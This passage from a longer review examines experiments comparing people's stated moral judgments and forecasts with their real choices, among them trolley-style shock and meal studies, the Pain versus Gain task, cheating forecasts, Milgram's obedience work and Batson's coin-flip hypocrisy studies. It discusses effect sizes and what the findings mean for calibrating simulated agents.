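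Their larger complaint was that the experiment used trolley problems to measure differences between people, which is not what they were designed for. Researchers use them to find out why the same person accepts turning the switch but rejects pushing the man. The Harvard pair compared this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The illusion reveals something about how everyone sees, but it isn't meant to measure a person's eyesight. The Ghent researchers replied that both uses are legitimate, and pointed out that the Harvard pair had cited studies in which trolley answers revealed differences between people.

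### Missing judgments and deceived students

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) pointed out that Bostyn et al. had never asked anyone whether pressing the button was right. The study could therefore show a gap between forecasts and choices, but it gave only weak support for a gap between judgments and behavior. The objection is correct, and the ten dilemmas do not resolve it. A student who approves of pushing a man off a bridge but does not press the button may be inconsistent, or may see the two cases differently.

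Colman and his co-authors had run their own experiments on real trolley-like choices, with children's meals at stake instead of pain. They had found the opposite shift, with fewer people intervening than said they would. The Ghent researchers answered that a donated meal is a benefit that would not exist without the experiment, and that the children were on another continent. They had wanted to study a choice about inflicting harm, with the victims in the room.

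Colman also objected to the deception. Experimental economists have banned it since the 1990s because people who have been deceived become suspicious and can stay that way for months. Students are especially likely to have heard about such tricks, so he asked whether the participants had seen through this one.

The Ghent researchers replied that a student's belief at the moment of choosing depends on how convincing the set-up is, so actually shocking the mice after the timer ran out would not have made the students at the cages any more likely to believe it. This is true of a single experiment, though the researchers conceded that deception might make participants more distrustful in later ones. They also corrected Colman for writing as if the students' discomfort was the only evidence of belief, when they had asked about belief directly. However, the direct answers averaged 55% certainty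 that the mice were safe, which supports Colman's case more than the discomfort ratings weaken it.

### What trolley answers are for

Bialek (2019) and two colleagues disputed the assumption that moral psychology should aim to predict what people do in emergencies, not the findings themselves. Few people ever have to choose whom to sacrifice, but everyone judges those who do, and uses these judgments to decide whom to trust, befriend or vote for. Imagined dilemmas are a reasonable way to study such judgments. For example, people tend to think badly of someone who would sacrifice one to save five, and Bialek suggested that this may be why many dislike health economists, who have to put a price on lives. Judging by the mouse experiment, most of these critics would probably make the same choice in the economists' place.

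The Ghent researchers largely agreed, though they thought such conflicts were more common than Bialek did, since even a white lie does a small wrong for a greater good. Bialek's argument gives a reason to collect people's moral judgments even if they predict nothing about behavior. Anyone who wants to know how people will react to a person's or machine's choices needs to know what those people approve of.

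Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that calling the button press "consequentialist" assumes that people facing a dilemma reason only by consequences or by rules, that each kind of reasoning always leads to the same act, and that nobody makes a mistake. A student who presses at random or panics as the timer runs down breaks these assumptions but would still be labeled consequentialist.

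More people chose to shock the one mouse at the cages than on paper. Quinlan and Cohen suggest that a response bias could explain this, if people weigh the options the same way in both settings but need less persuading to act at the cages. This is simpler than supposing that the students switched to another kind of moral reasoning, though it does not explain why real cages would make people readier to act. A simulated agent could reach the same 84% through concern for the five mice or merely through a readiness to press buttons, so matching the rate would not show which was responsible.

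### What a replication has to settle

In their reply, the Ghent researchers asked for large replications by other laboratories, preferably preregistered, with the analysis plan published before data collection. They had not preregistered the 2018 study, which is partly why researchers could argue afterwards about which score to use.

We can estimate from the 2018 figures how many students a replication needs to test with live mice. The estimates below assume the same ten dilemmas, the same 84% rate of pressing the button, and a target of an 80% chance of a significant result.

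| If the true odds ratio at the cages is | Students needed at the cages |
|---|---|
| 2.14 (as in the imagined version) | about 340 |
| 1.68 (as in the pooled data) | about 730 |
| 1.35 (as observed at the cages) | about 2,200 |

A few hundred students would be enough to find a link as strong as the one with forecasts, or to make such a link unlikely, but not to tell a weak link from none. Showing that judgments relate more closely to imagined choices than to real ones would also take more than 2,000 students in total, if the true difference is as large as it looked in 2018.

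On the 2018 data alone, the average shift held up in the Tilburg reanalysis. Its main weaknesses are the students' doubts about the shock and the other differences between the two groups. The claim that dilemma answers are unrelated to a person's choice did not hold up, because the data fail to show a link but don't show that there is none. The same limitation applies to the failure of the personality scales. No one seriously challenged the links with doubt, discomfort and speed.

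A designer with a simulated version of the cages could aim for 84% of agents to press, so long as the agents are also unsure whether the shock is real. It is less clear how strongly an agent's stated judgments should predict its choice, because the results from the students in Ghent are consistent with any odds ratio from 0.66 to 2.7. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment by the same group, answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. This suggests that stated judgments do help predict behavior, though the experiment was not a replication, since the potential victims were people.

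## Sacrificial choices that affect real people: shocks, meals and payments

Many of the students at the mouse cages doubted that any animal would suffer. The experiment in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* left less room for doubt because people received real shocks. Three people sat in a laboratory with electrodes on their wrists. Two were about to get a painful but safe shock, and the participant could either do nothing or redirect the electricity to the third. All three were confederates, meaning they worked with the researchers, but they felt real pain.

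*What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, by Bostyn, describes two studies in which 794 people faced this choice. Two weeks before the laboratory session, participants answered a series of imagined dilemmas, including a trolley problem and the case of a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. In the laboratory, those who wanted to spare the pair walked up to the third person, looked them in the eyes and pressed a button on their shoulder. Participants then watched the volunteers receive the shocks and faced the same choice again.

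### How well the imagined dilemmas predicted the first choice

The researchers write in their abstract that answers to the imagined dilemmas "moderately predict real-life behavior", while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. These descriptions are compatible because psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 moderate, and a correlation of about 0.2 would suit either. With 794 participants, any correlation above about 0.07 is statistically significant. The link is probably real, but its significance doesn't show that it is strong.

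A correlation of 0.2 would be of limited use for predicting one person's choice. If four in five participants redirected the shock, about 88% of the half who most approved of sacrifice in the imagined dilemmas would have done so, compared with about 72% of the other half. The best guess about anyone in either half would still be that they redirected it.

The link in the shock experiment would still be as strong as the one that the mouse experiment found only between students' judgments and their forecasts. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) equated the odds ratio for that link, 2.14, with a correlation of about 0.21. By the same conversion, the odds ratio of 1.35 for real choices at the cages is a correlation of about 0.08. Bostyn et al. took that result to mean that judgments and real choices were not linked, but the shock experiment, in which about four times as many people made a real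 choice, suggests that they are.

The first study also tested whether people are more reluctant to harm someone at close range. Some participants had to act up close, and others could redirect the shock from a distance. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported only this study, with 438 participants. Distance had no significant effect on what participants did. If half the participants were in each group and about four in five redirected the shock, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points, but could easily have missed one of 5.

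A gap as large as the one between most people's verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases would have shown up. But closeness is only one difference between those cases, and the third volunteer was not the means of protecting the others, as the man on the footbridge is. The second study varied the potential victims' gender, which had no significant effect either.

### Choosing a second time

About a third of participants switched when they faced the choice again (35% in the earlier version of the paper). Bostyn says their first decision "told us nothing" about their second. These statements seem to conflict, because if two-thirds of people repeat their choice, the first looks like a fairly good guide to the second.

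They can both be true if one option was much more popular than the other. If a share *p* of people choose the popular option in each round, and the two choices are unrelated, then

share who switch = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

An even split (*p* = 0.5) would mean that half of them switch. With *p* = 0.8, 32% switch, and with *p* = 0.79, a third do. The two statements therefore agree if nearly four in five people chose the same option in each round. They would also agree if the share changed between rounds, for example by falling from 90% to 71%. This is an inference from two summary statements, and it does not show which option was popular. Redirecting is more likely, since most people at the mouse cages pressed the button.

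Suppose 79 of 100 people redirect the first shock. In the second round, 62 of these 79 redirect again and 17 do nothing. Of the 21 who did nothing in the first round, 17 redirect and 4 do nothing again. In all, 34 people switch, and about four in five of each group redirect the second shock.

In this example, most people who did nothing at first switch, but most who redirected the shocks do not. A concern for fairness, the main motive for switching, would produce this pattern. The number of shocks measures the harm done by acting on that concern.

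| Choices in the two rounds | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each of the pair | Total shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect both times | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirect once, do nothing once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing both times | 0 | 2 | 4 |

People who did nothing in the first round have two reasons to redirect the shock in the second, because doing so spreads the pain and causes less of it. People who redirected it in the first round have to choose between these aims, because they can spare the single person a second shock only by letting two people suffer.

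Responses to the imagined dilemmas predicted what people did, so the choices were not pure noise, even though those in the two rounds were unrelated. By the second round somebody had already suffered, which made it a different choice, so it cannot be used to measure how reliable the first one was.

The participants' explanations were just as varied. Some compared the amounts of suffering, and others refused to harm anyone actively. Some thought pain is easier to bear in company, and one said the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

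These explanations make the usual labels unreliable. Someone who does nothing because they think two people suffering together are better off than one person suffering alone is trying to minimize suffering, but researchers would record the choice as deontological. Someone who redirects the second shock only because it is the single person's turn would count as making the consequentialist choice.

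A designer who only checks how many simulated agents redirect the first shock would miss all this. An agent that minimizes the number of shocks will redirect both times. An agent with the compassion circuit that Byrnes proposes probably will too, since the formula depends on how people feel now and not on what they have already been through. To match the human participants, some agents would have to accept more shocks in total for a fairer distribution.

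### Meals for children in Uganda

The imagined dilemmas in the shock experiment described different situations from the real one, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the average shift between imagined and real choices. Colman and his co-authors had measured such a shift several years earlier, in the meal experiments that they later compared with the mouse study. In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) showed participants at the University of Leicester photos and short biographies of children at an orphanage in northern Uganda. They told participants that they had set aside money for one meal for each child, at about 30p a meal.

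A ball then moved across a computer screen toward photos of five of the children, who would lose their meals if it hit them. Clicking a switch within 11 seconds sent the ball toward a single child instead. The researchers did not deceive participants, and took one meal out of their donation if the participant clicked and five if not.

Of the 45 British participants, 80% clicked the switch, compared with 49% of the 61 Chinese participants. Of the other foreign participants, none of whom were native English speakers, 69% clicked it, so being abroad or working in a second language does not seem to explain the low Chinese figure.

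In a second experiment, the researchers described the same situation to 55 other British and 45 other Chinese participants and asked whether they would click. 91% of the British and 73% of the Chinese said they would. More people said they would click than actually did, the reverse of what happened with the mice.

The Chinese shift of 24 points has a margin of error of about 18, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The British shift of 11 points has a margin of about 14, so it could be a chance result. Combining the two gives a shift of about 16 points, with a margin of 11.

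The experiments differed in more than whether the meals were real. Participants in the first had 11 seconds to act, and the researchers counted anyone who had not clicked by then as choosing to do nothing. Those in the second had as long as they liked. The Chinese participants did the first experiment in English and the second in Chinese, and using Chinese may have helped them understand the choice. Gold and colleagues mention all these possibilities, and also suggest that taking a meal from a child may be harder than people imagine.

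### Verdicts on the meals

The meal experiments are unusual because participants also judged whether the act was morally right. Those who had just made the real choice rated switching from 1 (definitely wrong) to 9 (definitely right). Leaving out people who chose the neutral midpoint, 70% of the British and 48% of the Chinese participants judged it right. These figures were close to the shares who had clicked to switch, and the difference was not statistically significant.

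The matching averages do not show that the people who clicked were the ones who approved. They also omit almost a third of the Chinese participants, who chose the midpoint. Because everyone gave their rating after acting, some may have adjusted it to justify what they had done.

Gold and colleagues doubt this last explanation, that people adjust their verdicts to fit their choices, because of the answers to the imagined version. Only 5 of the 55 British participants said they would not click, but 17 said that clicking would be morally wrong. At least 12 people therefore expected to do something they called wrong. This is a reasonable argument, but people may feel less need to justify an act they have only imagined than one that has just taken a meal from a child.

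Similar shares of British (31%) and Chinese (36%) participants said that clicking would be morally wrong. But their forecasts differed by 18 points, and their real choices in the first experiment differed by 31. A designer who used only yes-or-no verdicts as reference data could fit the same agent to both groups and be badly wrong about how one of them behaves.

The researchers suggest that the Chinese participants were more inclined to let events run their course. Their average agreement with a statement about believing in fate was 4.66 out of 7, compared with 3.72 for the British participants. Among the 12 who said they would not click, four thought they had no right to decide, and four appealed to the equal worth of each child. The researchers asked about fate after the participants had made their forecasts, so the forecasts may have influenced the answers. All of these participants came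 from one British university and may not be typical of people in China.

Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, used the meals to create a version of the footbridge case. In one condition, participants could save the five meals by clicking the switch. In the other, they had to drag the photo of the single child into the path of the ball. Significantly more people judged the clicking permissible than the dragging, as with the original trolley problems, but the proportions who actually clicked and dragged did not differ significantly.

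These results do not show that the way harm comes about affects what people approve of but not what they do. That inference repeats the mistake Gelman described, and Colman, Gold and Pulford acknowledge in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the second result is not evidence that the acts were equally common. Still, dragging a photo is a mild substitute for pushing a man off a bridge, and it was enough to change people's verdicts, so the participants evidently saw a moral difference between the two versions.

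People's judgments of whether the act was permissible also differed significantly from what they did, but their ratings of how right it was were related to their behavior. This may be because ratings capture differences that a yes-or-no judgment misses. Two people can both call an act permissible while only one thinks it is clearly right, and that person has more reason to do it.

People who observed the choice judged it more right to act than people who had to make it. Gold and colleagues think that participants saw something discreditable even in doing the right thing, and that they also had non-moral reasons for acting or holding back. For example, someone can believe it is right to take away one meal to save five and still not want to be the person who does it.

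Moral judgments can also change when a described choice becomes a real one. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) recreated some of their written scenarios in the laboratory, with quiz contestants who stood to lose their winnings. People judged the real decisions differently from the written ones. A designer who wants agents to match human moral judgments therefore has to specify whose judgments, and whether those people read about the choice, watched it or made it themselves.

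### Other people's dollar bonuses

The meal experiments compared different groups of people, and the shock experiment followed the same people for two weeks. In a preregistered study, *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) returned to people after four to five years. The 301 online participants who completed it had first answered six imagined trolley dilemmas with lives at stake, and later made a new set of choices about money.

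In the new task, a trolley headed toward bags of money, each standing for another participant's $1 bonus. Participants could do nothing and let it destroy the bags on the main track, or pull a lever and destroy those on the side track. They made this choice for 15 combinations of zero, one, three or five bags on each track. To determine real payments, Dickinson would then randomly pick one scenario and one participant to be the decision-maker, whose own bonus was safe.

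In 12 of the 15 scenarios, the tracks held different numbers of bags. Dickinson classed people as consistently consequentialist if they chose the smaller loss in all 12. He also recorded whether they ever let the larger loss happen, or ever pulled the lever when this did not reduce the loss. He tested whether people who showed each pattern in the old dilemmas were more likely to show it again, controlling for age, sex and several other characteristics.

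| Pattern of choices | Increase in probability if the person had shown the same pattern years before | *p* (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Always chose the smaller loss (12 scenarios) | 13 points | .003 |
| Always chose the smaller loss (6 scenarios with bags on both tracks) | 7 points | .058 |
| Let the larger loss happen at least once | 18 points | .035 |
| Pulled the lever at least once for an equal or larger loss | 13 points | .072 |
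| Pulled the lever at least once for a larger loss | 5 points | not significant |

A person's answers about lives therefore had some connection with their choices about money years later. The first result would remain significant after a correction for five tests. But it is not clearly about sacrifice, because half of the 12 scenarios had one empty track. Someone who pulls the lever to destroy three bags when the main track is empty faces no moral dilemma and is being careless or spiteful. When Dickinson kept only the scenarios with bags on both tracks, the link fell by about half and was no longer significant by the usual standard.

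The percentages that Dickinson gives for two halves of his sample imply that only 40 of the 301 participants (13%) did not always choose the smaller loss, the consequentialist option, in those six scenarios. The 18-point result depends on even fewer people, since only 14 participants ever let the larger loss happen. These small numbers are a weakness, which the mouse experiment shared.

The preregistered hypothesis was also about immoral choices, those that let the larger loss happen or caused a needless one. It did not cover consistent consequentialist choice, for which the evidence was strongest. A one-sided test is reasonable for a prediction made in advance, but using one here makes the strongest result look somewhat more planned than it was.

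The stakes were also low. A scenario with five bags on one track and one on the other requires a group of seven, including the decision-maker. A participant's choice in that scenario had at most a 1 in 105 chance of counting, because both the scenario (1 in 15) and the participant (1 in 7) had to be selected. Choosing the larger loss would cost the others $4 if it counted, or about 4 cents on average. Dickinson recommends repeating the study with different stakes.

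Participants' scores on a cognitive reflection test predicted their choices more dependably than their old trolley answers did. The six-question test, which they had taken earlier, measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Each extra correct answer raised the probability of consistent consequentialist choice by about 3 percentage points. Better scorers were also less likely to make the choices that Dickinson classed as immoral. The personality traits he measured did little to predict either outcome.

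Cognitive reflection might therefore explain why people who made immoral choices in the old dilemmas tended to make them again. It can't easily explain the link for consequentialist choices, because people with higher cognitive reflection scores were less likely to choose the consequentialist option throughout the earlier study but more likely to choose it in the new one.

The participants also treated action and inaction differently. Each extra bag on the main track made them about 18 percentage points more likely to pull the lever, while each extra bag on the side track made them about 27 points less likely to. Dickinson attributes this to a reluctance to depart from the default. Some preference for inaction, which an agent that only counted the bags would not have, seems to affect real choices as well as verdicts.

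### Why the average shift changed direction

Of these three lines of work, only the meal experiments compared forecasts with choices in the same situation. Dickinson's old dilemmas were about lives, while his new ones were about bonuses. The meal results can therefore be compared only with the mouse results.

| Harm and participants | Said they would act | Acted | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
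| Painful shock to a mouse, students in Ghent | 66% | 84% | +18 points |
| Lost meal, British participants | 91% | 80% | −11 points |
| Lost meal, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | −24 points |

The shift was 18 points with mice and a combined −16 points with meals. The difference is about 34 points, with a margin of error of about 16, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The kind of harm might explain it, and Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people redistribute pain differently from money. But the victims also differed in species and in distance from the participants.

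Each shift also has a more mundane explanation. Students at the cages doubted that the shock was real, which would make pressing the button easier. Participants with 11 seconds to save the meals may have run out of time, which would lower the number who clicked. The mouse experiment also had a time limit, but running out of time can't explain why more students pressed the button than said they would. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the harm while holding constant the time limit and participants' confidence that the stakes were real.

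Until then, a designer has no general correction to apply to forecasts, because the average from one kind of harm is a poor guide to another. Adding 18 points to what people say they would do would match the students in Ghent, but it would predict that more than 100% of the British participants would click the switch.

### How strong the individual link is

The evidence on individuals is more consistent. In the shock experiment, the bonus task and the 2015 meal experiment, people's earlier answers or their ratings of the act were related to what they did, and the weak estimate from the mouse cages was in the same direction. The studies aren't exactly comparable, because participants in the meal experiment judged the choice they faced, while those in the others judged different dilemmas. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that finds no link.

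With two assumptions, the bonus result can be converted to a correlation and compared with the others. If about 80% of Dickinson's participants always chose the smaller loss, and between half and four-fifths had done so in the old dilemmas, the 13-percentage-point increase corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.13 to 0.16. That is between the 0.08 from the mouse cages and the 0.2 that would fit the descriptions of the shock experiment. The link between judgment and behavior is weak but probably positive.

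Noise in single choices may hide a stronger relation between imagined and real choices. The imagined dilemmas also covered very different situations from the real ones, and someone who would redirect a shock may have good reasons not to bomb a kindergarten.

A designer who wants simulated agents to show the same link between stated judgments and choices can run thousands of them and measure it precisely, but the human figure is less certain. Even with 794 people, a correlation of 0.2 would have a margin of error of about 0.07, so agents with a correlation anywhere from 0.13 to 0.27 would be consistent with the data.

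## Gain against harm: what people say they would do for money, and what they do

The participants who redirected a shock from two people to one gained nothing by it, but much ordinary wrongdoing benefits the wrongdoer. Like the diner with extra change, the wrongdoer faces a temptation rather than a moral dilemma. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (2026), for example, counts choices between one's own benefit and other people's interests as moral dilemmas and discusses them alongside the trolley problem.

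When people face a temptation, most agree which option is morally better, so those who don't act as they predicted have behaved either worse or better than they expected. Psychologists have found examples of both.

### Twenty pounds and twenty shocks

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, argue that most daily moral choices set harm to others against personal gain. To study this conflict, they designed the Pain versus Gain task and recruited volunteers in Cambridge for what they called a study of economic decisions. Each volunteer, called the Decider, met a Receiver who was secretly working with the researchers. The Decider sat in the Receiver's chair, felt a mild sample shock, then went to another room and got a real £20 note.

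In each of 20 rounds, the Decider could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock to the Receiver. Paying nothing meant the strongest shock, and paying the full £1 prevented it. The Decider then watched what seemed to be live video of the Receiver's hand. The video showed real shocks that the researchers had filmed in advance. At the end, the Decider pressed a button that multiplied the remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so the most anyone could win was £200.

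The 20 Deciders kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. The gap of about £11 has a margin of error of about £3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small.

FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that the rule against harming others has "surprisingly little influence" when there is a large gain to be made, but the Deciders spent an average of £7.48 to reduce a stranger's pain. If every multiplier was equally likely, each pound was worth an average of £5.50 by the end, so they gave up about £41 each.

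The readers apparently could not compromise by paying, say, 40p a round. The description asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop every shock or keep the money, and the results look like yes-or-no answers. If 24 people gave up all £20 and 2 kept it, the average amount kept would be £1.54, with a standard deviation of £5.43. The reported figures are £1.53 and £5.43.

This difference in format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the Deciders also had to choose between £0 and £20, and each picked whichever was closer to the amount they actually kept. If those amounts followed a bell curve, about 70% would have kept everything, compared with 2 of the 26 readers. But people may not round this way. Someone who would leave a stranger with 20 moderate shocks might refuse to allow 20 of the strongest.

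The researchers had also asked 88 other people whether future participants would inflict more or less harm in the real task than in the imagined one. Of these, 74% expected less harm in the real task, but participants inflicted more. The question was only about the direction of the difference, so the answers don't show how much money people expected others to keep. Some may have been right about the real task but wrong about the imagined one, since it would be reasonable to expect people to give more shocks when nobody feels them.

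None of these groups said whether keeping the money was morally wrong, so the experiment compares forecasts with choices and doesn't show that the Deciders broke their own moral rules. But the researchers suggest that moral beliefs may have little effect on choices when the gain is large.

### Did the Deciders believe in the shocks?

Disbelief was less of a problem here than in the mouse experiment, where students were on average 55% sure that no animal would suffer. On a scale from 1 (completely believed) to 8 (did not believe), the Deciders averaged 1.85 after the researchers excluded four people with serious doubts. The researchers reasoned that anyone who kept the money because the shocks seemed fake would have been eager to say so, to avoid looking callous.

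The correlation between doubt and money kept was 0.28, which was not significant, but with only 20 people the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The 15 most trusting Deciders kept £11.75 on average, which implies that the other five kept about £14.80. Doubt may have raised the average a little, but the trusting 15 still kept more than seven times as much as the readers.

### Adding detail to the imagined version

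FeldmanHall and colleagues then ran three more imagined versions, each closer to the real task than the one before.

| Version | People | What it added to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26 | |
| Longer description | 63 | More detail about the situation |
| Trial by trial | 18 | The 20 rounds on a computer |
| Near-real | 15 | Meeting the Receiver and feeling the sample shock |
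| Real | 20 | The £20 note, apparently real shocks, the video |

The average amount kept rose significantly with each step up to the near-real version. People in that version knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary, but on average they kept almost the same amount as people in the real version, who believed in both (*p* = .91).

The researchers argue that people given a bare description have to imagine the situation, and they fall back on the rule against causing harm. With more detail, the money influences them more. The longer description was still only text, so detail probably does matter. From the trial-by-trial version on, however, participants also had 20 graded choices, so the design cannot separate the effect of the added realism from that of the added options.

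The match is also imprecise. If the near-real group varied about as much as the Deciders, the true difference between them could be as large as £3 in either direction. That is small beside the £11 gap, but it would matter if the near-real figure were used in place of the real one. Different people took part in each version, so the results cannot show whether people who are generous with imaginary money are also generous with real money.

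Later researchers have used this kind of choice for other purposes. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), participants traded money for shocks, which went to a stranger in half the trials and to themselves in the other half. They knew the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen trial at the end. The design measures how much more people will pay to spare themselves than someone else, but it does not repeat the comparison between real and imagined choices.

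Evidence from economic games supports the near-real result. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (2026) cites research in which people behaved similarly in real and hypothetical tasks. Participants in the paper's own study knew that some of their interactions would be real and others hypothetical, but learned which only afterwards. This method avoids some of the deception that economists object to and would suit a larger repeat of the Pain versus Gain task.

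The format of the question matters as much to a designer as the stakes. An agent whose compassion drive matches people's answers to the short description would pay almost any amount to stop the shocks, while one that matches their choices in the real task would spend about 37p of every pound. A fair test would give the agent the same 20 choices as the Deciders. If the near-real result is right, people who imagine those choices in detail could supply much of the reference data without anyone staging a shock.

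### Cheating less than forecast

In the Pain versus Gain task, people behaved worse than readers had forecast. In an experiment reported in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (Teper et al., 2011), people behaved better than forecast.

Students had to solve 15 tedious sums, such as adding and subtracting a string of ten numbers, for a prize of $5 if they got at least 10 right. The experimenter told them that a software glitch would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar, and they believed that nobody could tell whether they had. A second group saw the same problems one by one and, instead of solving them, said each time whether they would reveal the answer.

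The students who took the test cheated on 0.96 problems on average, while the forecasters predicted that they themselves would cheat on 4.82. The two groups totaled 39 students, and the gap was about one standard deviation (*d* = 0.98). The forecasts varied widely (*SD* = 5.32), so some forecasters must have expected to cheat on most of the test and others hardly at all.

Sensors recorded the students' heartbeat and sweating throughout. Students who could cheat were more aroused than the forecasters, and Teper suggests that people forecast badly because they don't anticipate these feelings. The heart measures of students who could cheat also differed from those of a control group who did the sums with no chance to cheat, but their sweating did not, so part of the arousal may have come from the arithmetic.

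*Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) summarizes a much larger replication by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad of the Norwegian School of Economics. It was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. They ran the test online and found the same error in two experiments, one with 1,839 people in Canada (*d* = 0.69) and one with 1,381 in the United States (*d* = 0.72), though the effect was somewhat smaller than in Toronto. Trying to correct people's forecasts made no difference.

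The result did not extend to another way of cheating. Bø and Sjåstad also used a "mind game", which usually pays people for reporting that a guess they made only in their heads was correct. In the mind game, forecasts and conduct hardly differed (phi = 0.03). This may be because pressing a key to see an answer is a distinct act, which people may find harder to do than to imagine, while in the game they only have to misreport a thought. But nobody has tested this explanation, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

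Forecasts therefore don't consistently err in one direction, even when they all concern temptations. People underestimated how much money they would keep at a stranger's expense, overestimated how often they would press a key to cheat, and predicted their cheating in the mind game fairly accurately.

### Forecasts that flatter the forecaster

In four studies by Epley and Dunning, people expected to be kinder than their peers mostly because they overestimated their own generosity. Their predictions about others were considerably more accurate. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives figures from this research and from later work in the same laboratory.

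| Situation | Said they would | Thought others would | Did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game where betrayal pays | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help to pick them up, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

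Only the game sets a moral reason directly against money. Students who forgot about the daffodils or never passed the stall also count as not having bought one, so selfishness is not the only explanation for these gaps.

In the puzzle experiment, people predicted that being in a group would reduce others' helping by 22 points, close to the real drop of 27, but thought it would have no effect on themselves. They also overestimated how many others would help, by 22 points for people alone and 27 for people in groups. They were much better at judging the effect of the situation than how helpful people are.

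Individual prediction was also better than the averages suggest. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of whether they would vote correlated at 0.51 with whether they did. A stranger who knew five facts about a person's views on the election predicted that person's behavior almost as well (0.48). Both figures are more than twice the correlation of about 0.2 in the shock experiment, perhaps because voting is a familiar act and the forecast was about that same act.

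Later studies in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) again found that people from individualist cultures predicted they would behave better than they did, while people from collectivist cultures predicted their own conduct more accurately. In one study, children at a summer school on Mallorca said how many sweets they would give to other children. A week later, the British children gave far fewer than they had predicted, while the Spanish children gave about as many as they had said.

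Dunning worked on both the original studies and these repeats. Bø and Sjåstad's cheating experiments are a more independent test, and they support only part of the pattern. Their participants also thought themselves better than others, predicting that others would cheat much more than they would. But according to NHH's *About time* (2025), a notice of Bø's doctoral thesis, people overestimated how much others would cheat. They also overestimated their own cheating, but their forecasts about others were further from the truth.

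Epley and Dunning's explanation helps reconcile these results. Their last two studies suggest that people use base rates (how common a behavior is in the population) to predict what others will do, but not what they will do themselves. This can improve predictions only when people have some idea of the base rate. Students have often seen how many people buy flowers for charity, but few have any way of knowing how many would press a space bar in secret.

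### Forecasting obedience

Milgram's obedience experiments are a famous example of people failing to predict what others would do. In the version he published in 1963, 40 men were told to give another person supposed electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Milgram described the experiment to 14 Yale psychology students and asked how many people out of 100 would continue to 450 volts. Their average answer was 1.2, and the highest was 3. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did so.

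Milgram later asked psychiatrists, other students and middle-class adults how far they would go themselves, and all of them expected to stop before the end. So people's forecasts about themselves and about others both failed, and the Yale students' failure is harder to reconcile with the idea that people understand others well. The students had probably never seen anyone in that situation, which again suggests that forecasts about others depend on familiar base rates.

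The obedience Milgram found has held up in a partial repeat. For ethical reasons, Jerry Burger stopped his 2009 version at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. At that point 70% of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in a similar version by Milgram.

Milgram's participants were paid whether or not they obeyed, so they faced pressure rather than temptation. In a follow-up questionnaire, only a little over half said they had fully believed the shocks were painful. Doubt probably made it easier to continue, but the Yale students' predictions were off by more than 60 percentage points, and only a great deal of disbelief could explain the whole error.

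### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

People can also endorse a fair rule and then evade it. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three studies in which 80 female students divided two tasks between themselves and another participant, who would never know who had decided. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket, and the other was dull and earned nothing. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the better task.

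*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) gives more detailed results. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), students who had taken the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, and those who had given it away rated theirs 8.4. In a later version, the experimenters told the students that earlier participants thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and provided a coin. Ten students, half of the group, flipped it, and nine of them ended up with the better task. Honest flips would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

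How many of them cheated? If *s* is the share of flippers who take the better task, and a fair coin would give it to half of them, then

share of losing flippers who ignore the result = 2*s* − 1

Of the students who flipped a coin, 90% took the better task, so about four in five of those who lost the toss took it anyway. Students who used the coin rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on average, while those who took the better task without flipping rated theirs at 3.56.

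Batson's team first considered that students might have been vague about which side of the coin meant what. But according to *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), clearly labeling the sides did not produce a fair result either. Seating students in front of a mirror did, apparently because it made them compare their conduct with their standards. When the experimenters had not mentioned fairness beforehand, however, some students in front of the mirror changed their standards instead, deciding that taking the better task was moral.

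Later researchers have confirmed the cheating but not the mirror effect. Defever (2016), in *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiment with 161 students and found the same pattern of flipping and cheating. The mirrors in this experiment were meant to make students feel observed, but they had no detectable effect. Batson's groups were small, so the mirror result may have been a chance finding.

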